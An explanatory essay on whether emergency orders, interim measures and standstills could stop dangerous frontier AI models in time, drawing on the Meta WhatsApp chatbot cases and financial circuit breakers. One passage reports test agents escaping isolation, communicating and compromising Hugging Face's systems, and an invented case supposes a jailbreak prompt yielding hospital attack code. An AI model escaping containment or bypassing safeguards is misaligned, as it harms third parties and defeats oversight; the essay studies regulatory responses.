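# Interim measures and emergency regulatory powers: can they act fast enough for frontier AI?

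## What emergency powers are, and what "fast enough" means for an AI model

Emergency regulatory powers let a public authority order a company to stop or change something before an investigation has established whether the company broke the law. They exist because some harms happen before an investigation can finish. Aviation regulators use them to ground aircraft, and food inspectors use them to close kitchens. Whether they could also hold back a dangerous frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) depends largely on how quickly the authority can act compared with how quickly the danger turns into harm.

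The vocabulary is a nuisance, because each field of law grew its own. A restaurant is enough to sort most of it out.

### The terms, in one kitchen

An inspector in an English town finds rat droppings in a restaurant's flour. The ordinary route is a prosecution, in which the council gathers evidence, the owner answers it, and a court reaches a final decision. The restaurant can stay open in the meantime.

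An *emergency order* reverses that sequence. It binds at once because the danger is urgent, and the full hearing comes afterwards or not at all. Under *The Food Safety and Hygiene (England) Regulations 2013*, an inspector who is satisfied that the kitchen poses an imminent risk to health can serve a notice that shuts it immediately. The notice lapses after three days unless the inspector has applied to a magistrates' court for an order to replace it. The council must compensate the owner for losses unless it applied to the court in time and the court agrees that the danger existed on the day of the notice. If the owner fixes the problem and asks to reopen, the council has at most 14 days to decide.

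In American aviation law, under the U.S. Code's *§ 46105. Regulations and orders*, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration may respond to a safety emergency by issuing orders "immediately" and "with or without notice", and must then begin a proceeding about the emergency. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, an airline or pilot accused of a violation can ordinarily keep operating until the case ends, but an emergency order suspends or revokes their certificate immediately.

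An *interim measure* is a temporary order that an authority makes during an investigation, before a final finding of a breach. Suppose the inspector suspects, but has not yet shown, that the restaurant leaves nuts off its allergen labels. An order to take the doubtful dishes off the menu until the investigation ends would be an interim measure. Competition law has developed the idea furthest. According to the International Competition Network's *ICN Checklist for an Effective Use of Interim Measures* (2026), the authority must usually show that a breach is likely and that the need to prevent harm is urgent. It need not prove the breach as firmly as in a final decision. The OECD's *Interim Measures in Antitrust Investigations* (2022) adds that these conditions can trade off in practice, so authorities and courts might accept weaker evidence of a breach where the danger is extremely urgent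 or very large.

The line between interim measures and emergency orders is blurry. A company can normally respond before an agency imposes an interim measure, but in a few jurisdictions the agency may act without hearing from the company first. The measure is then effectively an emergency order.

A *recall* covers products that customers already have. If the restaurant has sold jars of its own chilli sauce and one batch contains glass, closing the kitchen does nothing about the jars in people's cupboards. The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. The Act uses "withdrawal" for keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. In news reports, however, a company that "withdraws" a model has usually taken it away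 from people who were already using it, which is closer to what the Act calls a recall.

A *standstill* is a rule that nothing may proceed until a fixed period has passed or an authority has given approval. It applies without an inspection or any evidence of a problem, as if no restaurant could serve its first meal until 30 days after filing its plans. Company mergers work this way. In the United States the initial wait is 30 days, according to A&O Shearman's *Fast or slow lane merger control review periods influence deal timelines*. In the European Union the wait has no fixed end for the deals the European Commission reviews, and the parties may not carry out the merger until the Commission clears it. *Court of Justice of the European Union Clarifies Scope of Standstill Obligation* (2018), by the law firm Cooley, explains that companies that move too early risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide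 turnover. The Commission had just fined the telecoms company Altice €124.5 million for doing so.

Finally, a *stay* is a court's suspension of an order while the court decides whether the order is lawful. If the restaurant owner wins one, the kitchen reopens that evening, even if the droppings are still there. The US Supreme Court remarked in *Nken v. Holder* (2009) that a stay "does not make time stand still". It only suspends the earlier ruling, and other events continue in the meantime.

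### From training run to release

An AI model passes through several stages, with no single moment of "release" at which a regulator could intervene. An order would have a different effect at each stage.

The first is training, in which a developer processes enormous amounts of data in a data centre to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An order at this stage would delay or halt the run before anyone could use the model, but the evidence of danger would mostly concern older models. Companies can also choose to delay training. Anthropic has put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, until at least January 2027 over safety and security concerns, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

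Then the company's own staff start using the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers increasingly using highly capable models for AI research itself, with limited outside oversight. An order could restrict that use, but the government would first have to know about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that problems in a public product tend to become visible, while internal use gives no such signals. Drug companies, by contrast, must file trial protocols and results with the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. It is also unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use at all, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). The nearest thing to a standstill at this stage is again voluntary. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using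 its most advanced models to improve future ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Testing overlaps with internal use and can itself do harm. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) describes how OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards in July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out onto the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. An order against releasing the models would not have prevented this.

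Staged release comes next, with a few users getting the model first and more getting it later. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a recent example. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had been previewing the model with the US government for about a month, and had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners. The preview opened on 26 June, and the broad release followed 13 days later, on 9 July. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that testing would continue during the preview, and that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. No law required the wait. Perez attributes it to voluntary agreements between the AI companies and the government, and notes that the executive order on frontier AI of the same month expressly declines to authorise mandatory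 preclearance.

Staged release is probably the best time for a regulator to intervene. Outsiders have started using the model and can warn of problems, and few enough people have it that a pause would still cause little disruption.

The path ends when the model becomes generally available, either as a hosted model or as an open-weight model. A hosted model runs on its provider's or a cloud company's computers, and customers use it over the internet, so the provider can cut off their access. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and ordering the developer to withdraw it does not recall the copies people have already downloaded.

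### Stopping, limiting and taking away

After a model is trained, an authority has roughly three options. It can block the release, allow it with conditions, or make the company withdraw a model that people already use. Withdrawal is the most disruptive because customers have by then built on the model.

Conditions can take many forms. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a framework for developers who discover a danger after release. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists the responses that framework covers, from restricting who may use the model, how often, with which features and for what purposes, up to full shutdown. A developer can combine these responses. A model might stay available to everyone but lose its ability to run code, or stay fully functional only for verified hospitals.

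This works only if the company has already built the controls. If it lacks the technical means to carry out a condition, it has to withdraw the model. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company took both offline for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

### Four intervals

Response time is the time from the first sign of danger to the moment the order takes effect. Emergency planners usually divide their work by type of activity. China's Emergency Response Law, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes it, has four phases: preparing for trouble, watching for it and raising the alarm, dealing with it when it comes, and rebuilding afterwards. That is a sensible way to assign jobs to ministries. It is less use for judging speed, because everything between the warning and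 the working order falls into the middle two phases. A finer division of that stretch gives four intervals:

1. *Noticing*: from the first sign of danger until someone with the power to act learns of it.
2. *Deciding*: from then until the authority settles on an order, including any time it spends gathering evidence and hearing the company.
3. *Notifying*: from the decision until the order reaches the company.
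4. *Compliance*: from the company's receipt of the order until the model is actually off, limited or held back.

"Kill switches" concern the fourth interval, compliance, which is often the smallest problem for hosted models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems confined to data centres as "relatively technically straightforward". The earlier intervals can use up all the available time, as in an escalator accident that Perez describes. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button nearby, which would have taken about a second. A transit worker shut the escalator off at 5:21, and the man died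 ten days later.

Detecting an AI incident may not reveal whose model caused it. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. A regulator trying to stop the source during those four days would not have known which company to contact.

The test of "fast enough" is then a single inequality. An order prevents a harm only if

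noticing + deciding + notifying + compliance < time from the first warning to the harm.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer is releasing a hosted model in stages. Twenty partners already use it, and the developer has announced general release for day 10. On day 0, a partner's security team finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards and makes the model write working attack code for hospital networks. The partners are trustworthy, so no harm occurs while only they have access. From day 10, anyone can try the same prompt.

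Suppose the partner takes two days to confirm the finding and call the regulator. What happens next depends on the kind of process the regulator has.

| Interval | Process of hours | Process of weeks | Process of six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Deciding | 12 hours | 18 days | 175 days |
| Notifying | 1 hour | 1 day | 1 day |
| Compliance | 3 hours | 1 day | 2 days |
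| Total | 2 days 16 hours | 22 days | 180 days |
| Measured against day 10 | 7 days 8 hours to spare | 12 days late | 170 days late |

The slowest column is realistic. Interim-measures proceedings, the fast track in competition cases, typically last less than a year, according to the International Competition Network. Quicker engineers would not make either of the slower processes fast enough. Even if notification and compliance took no time, the process that takes weeks would still finish on day 20.

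The hours-long process can also fail. Suppose the partner delays reporting the finding, out of embarrassment or because its contract is vague about whom to tell, and the regulator learns of it only after nine and a half days. The other three intervals still add up to 16 hours, so the order takes effect four hours after general release.

A standstill changes the other side of the inequality by delaying the harm. If a law barred general release until 30 days after day 0, the weeks-long process would finish eight days before the bar lifted. With a 14-day wait, the length Anthropic chose for its internal use, it would finish eight days too late. The six-month process would need a standstill like the one for European mergers, which lasts until the authority approves the merger.

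In this example, unlike in real cases, the regulator knows the harm cannot start before day 10, because the company has announced the date. If the danger is that someone will steal the model, or that an attacker already among the users will find the same trick, nobody knows the right-hand side of the inequality, and the regulator has to act on a guess. A late order can still be worth making. If the model is hosted, an order on day 22 would cut off every attacker who has not yet finished, though it would not have prevented the first attack.

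### The court's clock

None of the four intervals includes time in court. A company can comply with an order and sue on the same day. How long the lawsuit takes doesn't affect when the order takes effect, but it can determine how long the order lasts.

The rules mostly favour keeping the order in place at first. The International Competition Network reports that in most jurisdictions an appeal does not automatically suspend an interim measure, though in many of them a court may suspend it, for instance if it seriously doubts that the measure is legal. Under the American aviation rule *Petition for review of Administrator's determination of emergency* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), anyone disputing that an emergency exists must file within two days of receiving the order, and the review board has no authority to extend the deadline.

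In the invented case, the process that takes hours puts an order in force late on day 2, and the company asks a court for a stay on day 3. If the judge grants the stay on day 8 and the safeguards still have the same hole, general release goes ahead on day 10 as planned. The regulator's speed has then not delayed the release, because the order was in force only for five days when the company could not have released the model anyway.

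## Competition authorities: temporary orders during an investigation

A competition investigation into a large technology company can take years, and the rivals the authority hopes to protect may go out of business before it ends. Many competition laws therefore allow interim measures. Between December 2025 and June 2026, authorities in Italy, Brazil and the European Union each used that power against Meta over its ban on rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp. Italy acted 27 days after opening its case, while the EU took 187 days.

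### What the European Commission has to show

In the EU, the European Commission's power to issue temporary orders comes from Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, which governs its competition cases. The Commission needs a *prima facie case*, meaning evidence that at first sight suggests a breach of the law. It must also show that the matter is urgent because of the risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition.

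*Irreparable harm* is harm that a later ruling or payment could not undo. If a dominant wholesaler overcharges a bookshop, a court can make it pay the money back. But if the wholesaler cuts off supplies and the shop closes, a ruling three years later won't bring back the customers. Even the closure might not satisfy Article 8, which requires harm to competition in the market as a whole, because plenty of other bookshops may remain.

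The law firm Steptoe says the Commission has rarely used the power because this burden of proof is fairly high. Rivals can complain, but they have no right to an order, since the Commission acts on its own initiative. An order must have an end date, although the Commission can renew it.

The company's rights of defence take up most of the time. The Commission opens a case and sends the company a Statement of Objections, which sets out the suspected breach and the proposed order. The company can read the evidence in the Commission's file, reply in writing and ask for an oral hearing. The Commission must then consult a committee of national competition authorities before it issues the order, which the company can challenge at the EU's General Court. If the company changes its conduct during the process, the Commission may have to send new objections and wait for another reply.

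The EU's procedural deadlines alone would allow an interim order within weeks, but both of the Commission's orders under Regulation 1/2003 took much longer. Companies normally get at least four weeks to answer objections, but the Commission can cut that to one week for interim measures. The committee can then meet seven days after receiving the draft order.

### IMS Health and Broadcom

An earlier case helps explain the Commission's caution. In July 2001, under an older regulation, it ordered IMS Health, a company that sold data on medicine sales, to license its map of Germany to competitors. The map divided the country into 1,860 small areas, and the drug industry had come to rely on it. A court provisionally suspended the order on 10 August, 38 days after the Commission issued it, and in October extended the suspension until it could decide the full case. According to Steptoe, the court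 found serious reason to doubt the Commission's legal assessment and found that the harm was not irreparable. The Commission eventually withdrew the order.

It then imposed no interim measures for 18 years. The defeat most likely contributed to the gap, according to the law firm Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026).

The gap ended in October 2019, when the Commission ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying contract terms that pushed makers of television set-top boxes and modems to buy from it almost exclusively. (The Commission's press release on the Meta order misprints the year as 2009.) The Broadcom order came 112 days after the case opened. According to Steptoe, the Commission took the view in this order that it could act against harm that builds up gradually as a market develops, as well as against immediate threats. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner,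 said she did not expect to wait another 18 years for the next order, which came nearly seven years later.

### One policy, three authorities

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses that connect their own software to WhatsApp. A restaurant could still use AI to take orders, but no company except Meta could offer a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. The ban applied immediately to new chatbots and from 15 January 2026 to those already on the app.

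That notice period worked a bit like a standstill, because an authority that acted within the 92 days could prevent the expulsions instead of having to reverse them.

| Authority | Case begins | Order | Time taken | Time since Meta's announcement | Measured against 15 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 25 November 2025 | 22 December 2025 | 27 days | 68 days | 24 days early |
| Brazil | 21 November 2025 (complaint) | 12 January 2026 | 52 days | 89 days | 3 days early |
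| European Union | 4 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 187 days | 237 days | 145 days late |

For the newcomers, even the Italian order was 68 days late.

The wording of the legal test explains very little of this, because the Italian test is almost the same as the one in Article 8. When the Italian competition authority opened its interim proceedings, it quoted the Italian law, which requires urgency due to a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition, and a breach that is apparent on a summary examination (AGCM, 2025).

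AGCM had a head start because it had been investigating Meta since July for building its own assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, and already had a provisional view that WhatsApp was dominant. It interviewed OpenAI on 20 October, five days after Meta's announcement, and Meta on 22 October. It also set tight deadlines, giving Meta seven days from notification to submit a written defence and ask for a hearing. Meta filed on 5 December, and AGCM's board heard it on 16 December, together with OpenAI and a start-up called The Interaction Company of California.

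AGCM (2025) adopted its order six days later and still set out its reasons, in a document of 57 pages. It may have acted this quickly partly because it postponed a decision on a second measure it had considered, which would have stopped Meta from building its assistant further into WhatsApp. AGCM left that question to the main investigation, which is due to finish by 31 December 2026.

In Brazil, two chatbot companies, Luzia and Zapia, complained to the competition authority, CADE, on 21 November. CADE's investigators can impose an interim measure themselves, and a tribunal reviews it if the company appeals. Brazil's test is also somewhat easier to meet. *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner*, tribunal member Gomes's report on Meta's appeal, explains that merely "difficult-to-repair" harm can be enough, and that the investigators did not have to define the market precisely before acting.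 Still, CADE had granted interim measures in only 26 of the 80 past cases Gomes found in which someone had requested one.

The Commission opened its case nine days after the Italians and covered the rest of the European Economic Area. It announced its first objections on 9 February, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission threatens Meta with interim measures*. By then the ban had been in force for 25 days, so the Commission had missed the deadline before Meta received the objections. On 4 March, Meta let the chatbots back in for a fee. The Commission had to work out whether the fee amounted to a ban, send supplementary objections in April and give Meta another chance to reply. Of the 187 days, 97 came after Meta introduced the fee.

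All three authorities had a fairly easy prima facie case. In a February 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a dominant company that has opened a platform to outsiders may break the law by refusing access to one of them, even if the outsider could survive without it. AGCM relied on that ruling. A regulator dealing with a new kind of danger from an AI model would probably have no such precedent.

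In its defence, Meta argued that chatbots were overloading WhatsApp's systems and paying nothing, because WhatsApp does not charge businesses for replying to customers. AGCM answered that rival chatbots sent less than 1% of WhatsApp's roughly 150 billion daily messages, that Meta had supplied no real evidence of a technical problem, and that OpenAI had offered to share the costs. In Brazil, Meta pointed to three outages. Gomes noted that Meta had not shown a technical link between them and the chatbots, and that it had been willing to let the chatbots stay for another three months, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger.

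### Forty days without an order

Brazil's order came just in time. Meta told CADE on 16 January that it had taken steps to comply, but a federal court suspended the order on 22 January, ten days after CADE issued it.

Meta argued that because an appeal to CADE's tribunal does not suspend the measure, winning the appeal would achieve little by the time the tribunal heard it (summarised in Araujo and Martins, 2026, in *Boletim PFE/Cade*, a bulletin by CADE's own lawyers). That is a reasonable complaint, and the court at first accepted it. On 3 March the same court reversed its position, finding that suspending the measure could do more harm to competition and consumers than leaving it in place, because Meta's ban would give Meta AI an artificial monopoly inside WhatsApp. It also doubted that the measure was irreversible, since Meta could bring back its terms if it won. The next day CADE's tribunal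 upheld the measure unanimously.

During those 40 days Meta had been free to apply the ban, and it had removed chatbots from the app. Reviving the January order would not have restored them, so Gomes required Meta to let them resume their activities as before within five days of the decision's publication.

So the order, which at first only had to preserve the existing situation, now had to restore it. Access to a messaging app can be restored. But if a developer released an open-weight model during a 40-day suspension of an order against its release, reinstating the order could not undo the release, because people would already have downloaded the weights.

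### From a ban to a fee

Meta complied with the Italian order by rewriting its terms to exempt only WhatsApp users with Italian phone numbers, and the ban went ahead elsewhere. It then announced it would charge the chatbot companies for access in Italy, at about five euro cents per message according to press reports that Gomes cites.

In Brazil the price was US$0.0625 per message from 11 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction*. At that rate, someone who receives 20 chatbot replies a day would cost the chatbot company $1.25 a day, or $37.50 over a 30-day month. Most people use chatbots for free.

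Whether the fee broke the rules depended on the wording of each authority's order. AGCM had told Meta to suspend the terms it introduced on 15 October. In January, CADE's investigators had also barred any new terms that would have wholly or partly similar effects, even indirectly. That clause mattered in April, when CADE decided that charging the chatbots breached the measure and kept a daily fine of 250,000 reais running until Meta proves full compliance. Meta had argued that the measure did not forbid charging, and that the fee was commercially reasonable and consistent with other platforms.

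The Commission acted last, so it could see what had happened to the other authorities. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta must restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, when access was free. The Commission considered the fee, at first sight, equivalent in practice to the ban. Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reported that Meta had made one more offer in May, of a month's free access.

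An AI regulator would face the same drafting problem. If it blocks a model by name, the developer could retrain the model slightly and release it under another name. An order that describes the dangerous capability is harder to get around, but it is harder to write quickly.

Penalties for breaching an interim order vary widely. In Italy and the EU, the authority can impose up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply, which is about €21 million a day on Meta's 2024 turnover of €152 billion. The Commission can also fine a company up to 10% of its annual turnover. Brazil's daily fine is roughly €40,000 at 2025 exchange rates, around 500 times less than Meta's maximum daily penalty in Italy or the EU. A company of Meta's size could decide to pay the Brazilian fine and carry on.

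### Where the EU order stands

The Commission gave Meta five working days to comply. After the deadline, Steptoe noted that nobody had publicly confirmed whether the chatbots were back. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first (Ribera 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, stressed that the Commission was asking Meta only to go back to what it had been doing until January, not to build anything new.

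Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, in a statement quoted in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026). The objection has some merit, because the order covers ChatGPT as well as the start-ups whose survival most worried the Commission.

Meta filed its appeal at the General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. An appeal does not suspend an EU order, and no ruling had been reported by early December. The Commission published the full text of its decision on 20 October, 133 days after making it. In the decision, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that chatbots did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

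The appeal matters beyond WhatsApp because the EU is revising the law on the Commission's enforcement powers. A 2024 study cited by Houthoff reported calls for more interim measures and suggestions that the threshold for them was too high. The General Court suspended the Commission's interim order in IMS Health. If it strikes down the WhatsApp order, the case for a lower threshold gets stronger, but if it upholds the order, the existing power may look adequate.

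### Lower thresholds in Britain and France

The United Kingdom has already lowered its threshold. Under the Competition Act 1998, the Office of Fair Trading, then the competition authority, had to show a risk of "serious, irreparable damage". In 2013 Parliament changed this to "significant damage" to a particular person or category of person, with effect from April 2014, when the Competition and Markets Authority took over. The authority can also act to protect the public interest. It must first open an investigation, which requires only reasonable grounds for suspicion, and it must let the company respond before giving any directions. In the bookshop example, the closure of the one shop could now be enough to justify an order.

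Yet the British authority has rarely used the power. A lower threshold evidently does not produce orders by itself.

France uses interim measures much more. To order them, its competition authority has to find serious and immediate harm, but not irreparable harm, to the economy, the sector, consumers or just the company that complained. In April 2020 the authority ordered Google to negotiate with French news publishers over payment for their content, about five months after the publishers complained. In July 2021 it fined Google €500 million for failing to comply properly.

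Five months is not much quicker than the Commission's 187 days, and far slower than Italy, which had to meet the stricter test. There are too few cases to draw a firm rule, but the threshold seems to affect how often an authority acts more than how long it takes. Italy was fast because of an investigation already under way, a seven-day deadline and a willingness to drop part of the case. A legislature that lowered the standard of proof to get quick orders against AI developers could still end up with slow ones.

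There is a good argument for lowering it anyway. Gomes cites the economist Juliette Caminade, who proposed in a note for the OECD that an authority should act when it expects more irreparable harm from holding back than from wrongly intervening. This is close to the OECD's point that weaker evidence can be enough when the danger is greater, but it also counts the harm from a mistaken order.

### Mergers, where waiting is the default

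For large mergers, competition law avoids the problem with a standstill. The companies have to wait for the European Commission's clearance, so the Commission needs no prima facie case to hold up a deal. It has 25 working days for a first review, which is enough for most deals, and normally 90 more for an in-depth investigation.

This means delay hurts the merging companies, whereas in the WhatsApp case it gave Meta's assistant more time without rivals on the app. The merging companies therefore have a reason to hand over information promptly, but harmless deals have to wait too.

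A standstill depends on companies respecting it. In August 2021 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, completed its purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests, while the Commission was still investigating the deal. The Commission took 72 days, until 29 October, to impose interim measures that kept the two businesses apart, even though the merger rules did not require it to show irreparable harm. It later fined Illumina €432 million. In September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no authority to review the deal, so neither the fine nor the interim measures remained in force.

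Illumina had argued correctly from the start that the deal was outside the Commission's jurisdiction. A standstill for frontier models would invite a similar dispute over which models it covers. The legislature should define the covered models in advance, using criteria that a developer can check before it finishes training.

### Whose harm counts

The authorities issued the WhatsApp orders to protect competition among AI assistants, not to protect people from AI. AGCM considered the case urgent because people who could only use Meta AI on WhatsApp would get used to it, and would have less reason to switch as it learned their preferences. Meta would also collect conversations that it could use to train its models, while its rivals collected none. WhatsApp had 37 million users in Italy and the market was growing very fast, so AGCM did not think a final ruling could restore the competition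 lost in the meantime.

All of that is harm to competition. Each order increased the number of AI chatbots that people could reach through WhatsApp, and none depended on whether those chatbots were safe. Gomes came closest to addressing safety when he wrote that access to WhatsApp should not be a "blank check" and recommended that CADE's investigators examine whether the chatbot companies comply with other laws and what ethical standards they use.

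Strong evidence that a new model could help people attack hospital networks would not allow the Commission to act under Article 8. The danger might be grave and irreparable, but it would not be a danger to competition, and releasing a hazardous product is not in itself an abuse of market power. The British power to protect the public interest is worded more broadly, but it too is available only during a competition investigation.

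The Commission faced a similar limit with Meta. The Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law for the largest digital platforms, has its own interim measures, but the Commission can use them only against an apparent breach of a duty listed in the Act. Steptoe considered the possible duties and found that none properly fitted a ban on AI assistants. The duty to open messaging services to outsiders, for example, covers rival messaging services but not chatbots. Although Meta was already subject to the Act and the Commission considered the harm urgent, it had to use the older, more general competition rules. A safety regulator whose emergency power covers only a fixed list of duties could have the same problem if a model turns out to be dangerous in a way the list does not mention.

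## Financial regulators: trading halts, product bans and bank closures

Financial regulators have some of the fastest emergency powers in any field. American stock exchanges stop trading about a second after prices fall by a set amount, and California closed Silicon Valley Bank the morning after regulators learned that depositors were rapidly withdrawing their money. But the EU took six months to ban a product that lost money for most of its buyers. Unlike the powers used in the competition cases, none of these requires evidence that a company broke the law.

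### Halts that nobody has to order

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all US shares when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by a set percentage from the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. A fall of 20% at any time stops trading for the rest of the day.

The exchanges adopted the first circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and have since raised and lowered the triggers. According to *2020 hindsight* (von Althann, Alessi and colleagues, 2020), the breakers tripped only once before 2020, in 1997. Many people thought that halt was unnecessary, and the exchanges made the triggers harder to reach. In May 2010, prices plunged and recovered within minutes without tripping the breakers. The stock exchange IEX (2020) recalls a consensus that a halt would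 have been better, so the exchanges lowered the triggers.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% breaker tripped four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Halt began (New York time) | Fall by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

The 16 March halt came one second after the market opened. A computer receives a new value of the index every second and alerts the exchanges when it crosses the threshold, so detecting the fall and deciding to halt take almost no time. The exchanges halted more than 9,000 shares and funds this way. The slowest step was at the CME, which runs the main futures market, where staff stopped trading by hand after hearing about each halt on a conference call. That took about a minute, and some 4,400 contracts were traded during the delays.

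These details come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advice from large trading firms. It concludes that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Its main evidence is that second-to-second price swings subsided after trading resumed. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges (an industry group), describes a study that also favoured circuit breakers.

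The exchanges were evaluating their own rule, and nobody could observe what would have happened on those mornings without a halt. Prices also closed below the 7% threshold on three of the four days.

A halt is meant to give traders 15 minutes to find out what is going on, not to stop prices falling. The exchanges can rely on such a crude trigger because a false alarm delays trading by only 15 minutes.

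### Ten days, once

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend trading in a single company's shares if "in its opinion the public interest and the protection of investors so require". It can do this without a hearing or warning, even if the company has done nothing wrong. In March 2020 the SEC suspended trading in Zoom Technologies, a little-known company, partly because investors were mistaking it for the video-call company.

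This low threshold comes with a short time limit, originally ten days and now ten business days. For years the SEC avoided the limit by issuing one order after another. In April 1975 it suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, whose shares were at the centre of a Canadian police investigation into market manipulation, and it renewed the suspension each time it expired. After 37 orders, investors had been unable to trade the shares for just over a year. The SEC had already suspended trading in the same shares for 14 months over allegedly misleading press releases.

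Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 shares, sued and argued his own case. The U.S. Supreme Court ended the practice in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), holding that one set of circumstances justifies only one suspension. The Court described the power as a way to take emergency action for ten days while the SEC prepares slower remedies, such as an injunction. The SEC objected that injunctions take time and evidence. The Court called this a "familiar claim of many Government agencies" and replied that Congress had evidently thought ten days enough. Justice Brennan, concurring, was more critical of the SEC, pointing out that one suspension had lasted 13 years and that the agency never seemed to reveal its reasons.

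Sloan won two years after trading resumed. A ten-day order expires long before a court can rule on it, so the company's main protection is the time limit.

It also means that the authority needs a replacement ready before the order expires. In the invented case of the hospital attack code, a ten-day order taking effect late on day 2 would expire on day 12. The weeks-long process would not produce a replacement until day 22, and the developer could release the model in between.

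### The short-selling bans of 2008

The SEC has a broader power for market-wide emergencies, meaning sudden and excessive price swings or a substantial threat of them. It can change the trading rules immediately for up to ten business days and, if the emergency continues, extend the order to at most 30 calendar days in total.

It used this power on 18 September 2008, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The order banned most short selling in financial companies' shares, because regulators feared that short sellers were causing banks to fail. A short seller borrows a share and sells it, hoping to buy it back at a lower price. The ban lasted until 8 October and eventually covered nearly 1,000 companies.

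The short-selling ban was imposed quickly, but it seems to have been a mistake. *Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) compared the banned shares with similar shares outside the ban. Short selling of the largest banned companies fell by about 77%, so traders largely obeyed. But the banned shares became more expensive to trade, and their prices swung more within the day. Their prices rose at first, but this may have been due to the bank rescue the government was announcing at the same time, because shares added to the list later did not see a similar rise.

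*Short-Selling Bans around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2013) drew on a better natural experiment, because countries imposed and lifted their bans on different dates and for different shares. It used daily data on 16,491 shares in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009. The bans made shares harder to trade, especially those of small companies, and made prices slower to reflect bad news. They did not support prices, except possibly those of American financial shares, where the ban's effect is hard to separate from that of the bank rescue. Christopher Cox, who chaired the SEC during the American ban, said at the end of 2008 that its costs appeared to outweigh its benefits.

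Neither study can rule out that a ban saved a particular bank from a panic. Still, the episode is a warning about urgent orders in general, because the SEC acted within days and secured compliance but probably made the market worse.

The EU nevertheless made short-selling bans a standing power. Under a 2012 regulation, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) can restrict short selling across the EU for three months at a time. It can do so only if a threat to markets or financial stability crosses borders and national authorities have failed to deal with it adequately. The United Kingdom, then a member, asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the power, arguing that the EU treaties did not allow an agency so much discretion. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Jääskinen, also recommended annulment, but because he thought the power had the wrong legal basis.

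In *UK v Parliament and Council* (2014), the Court upheld the power anyway. It reasoned that the regulation set precise conditions, that ESMA had to consult other bodies, that the measures were temporary, and that courts could review them. The ruling suggests that the EU could give emergency powers to a specialised AI agency if the law sets similarly tight conditions.

### Banning a product for three months

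On 3 January 2018, ESMA gained a second power, over investment products, and soon used it on binary options and contracts for difference (CFDs). A binary option is a bet that pays a fixed sum if, say, the euro rises above a certain level in the next five minutes, and nothing if it does not. A CFD pays the change in the price of something the customer does not own. Customers usually traded CFDs with borrowed money, so they could lose more than they had put in. In its announcement, ESMA (2018) cited national studies in which 74–89% of ordinary customers' CFD accounts lost money, with average losses between €1,600 and €29,000 per client.

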